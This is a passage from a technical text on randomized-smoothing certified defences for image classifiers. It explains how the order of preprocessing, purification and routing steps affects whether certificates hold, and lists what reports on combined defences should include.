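In a certified defence, the order of the parts matters as well as how much each one improves robustness. In randomized smoothing, everything between adding the noise and taking the vote counts as the base classifier, so the certificate covers a denoiser, a pretrained encoder or an ensemble placed there.

A step before the noise is not covered automatically. Let $P$ be such a step, and suppose that it can enlarge a change to the image by a factor of at most $K$:

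$$\|P(x+\delta)-P(x)\|_2 \le K\|\delta\|_2.$$

A certified radius $R$ around $P(x)$ then guarantees only a radius of $R/K$ around the original image. For example, most classifiers first standardize the pixel values by subtracting an average and dividing by a typical spread. Dividing by 0.25 makes every change four times as large, so a radius of 0.64 after standardization guarantees a radius of only 0.16 around the original image. Salman and colleagues avoided this by adding the noise before standardization, which they made the first layer of the base classifier.

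For a purifier applied before the noise is added, $K$ may be huge or unknown. Rounding pixel values to multiples of 16 has no finite $K$, because an arbitrarily small change in a pixel can move its rounded value by 16 levels. Applying the purifier or the rounding after the noise solves the problem, but the certified radius then depends on how well the base classifier handles noisy input.

A step applied after the vote preserves the certificate if it uses only the winning label, for example by replacing "spaniel" and "terrier" with "dog". A step that uses the image again can invalidate the certificate. If a system uses an accurate ordinary classifier for images that seem harmless and a smoothed one for the rest, an attacker can alter an image so that it goes to the ordinary classifier, where no certificate applies. The same risk arises if the ordinary classifier answers whenever the smoothed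 one abstains, since an attack within the certified radius can sometimes cause an abstention. For a certificate to cover such a system, the designers also have to certify the choice of classifier, as dual smoothing does for its choice of noise level.

Pretraining, pseudo-labelling and adversarial training happen before certification. They affect the size of the certified radii but not their validity. The certificate covers only changes to the image being classified, so it offers no protection against poisoned training images.

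### What should a report on a combined defence contain?

Some general standards already exist. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a checklist that Huang and colleagues completed for their paper. It asks what kind of variation the error bars capture, how the researchers chose their settings, and whether the project used more computation than the published experiments. Huang and colleagues estimate 6,000 GPU-hours, including preliminary work. The checklist applies to all machine learning research, so it does not ask about attacks on a defence or interactions between its parts. A report on a combined defence should also fill those gaps:

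- The norm, the limit and what the attacker knows, including whether the attacker can predict any random numbers. The contribution of a part can change sign from one threat model to another.
- Standard and robust accuracy for every combination of parts, or an explanation of which combinations are missing. Removing parts one at a time can hide almost the whole gain when they overlap.
- An adaptive attack on each version, with its steps, noise draws and method of computing gradients. Otherwise a part can get credit for defeating a weak attack. Huang and colleagues cite a classifier built on frozen diffusion features that had 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 17.3% once the attack averaged over the noise.
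- The number of test images, how the researchers chose them, and the result for each image. Readers need these to calculate sampling error and make paired comparisons.
- The number of training runs and, separately, of repeated tests. Variation between trained networks is different from variation between attacks on one network.
- The number of settings tried for each version and the data used to choose among them, so that readers can judge the selection bias.
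- All training data, including the data behind pretrained weights and generators, along with network sizes, training computation and time per prediction. A gain may come from any of these instead of from the method.
- For certified systems, the order of the parts, the point where the noise enters, the units of the radius, the number of noisy copies, the failure probability and the abstention rate. Certified accuracy counts an abstention and a wrong answer equally, but a user may not. At a radius of 1.0, the best network of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 29.5% of images during certification, while Salman and colleagues' best network with SmoothAdv and pretraining abstained on 3.9%.
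- Code and trained weights, because someone may later find a stronger attack and will need the original system to test it.
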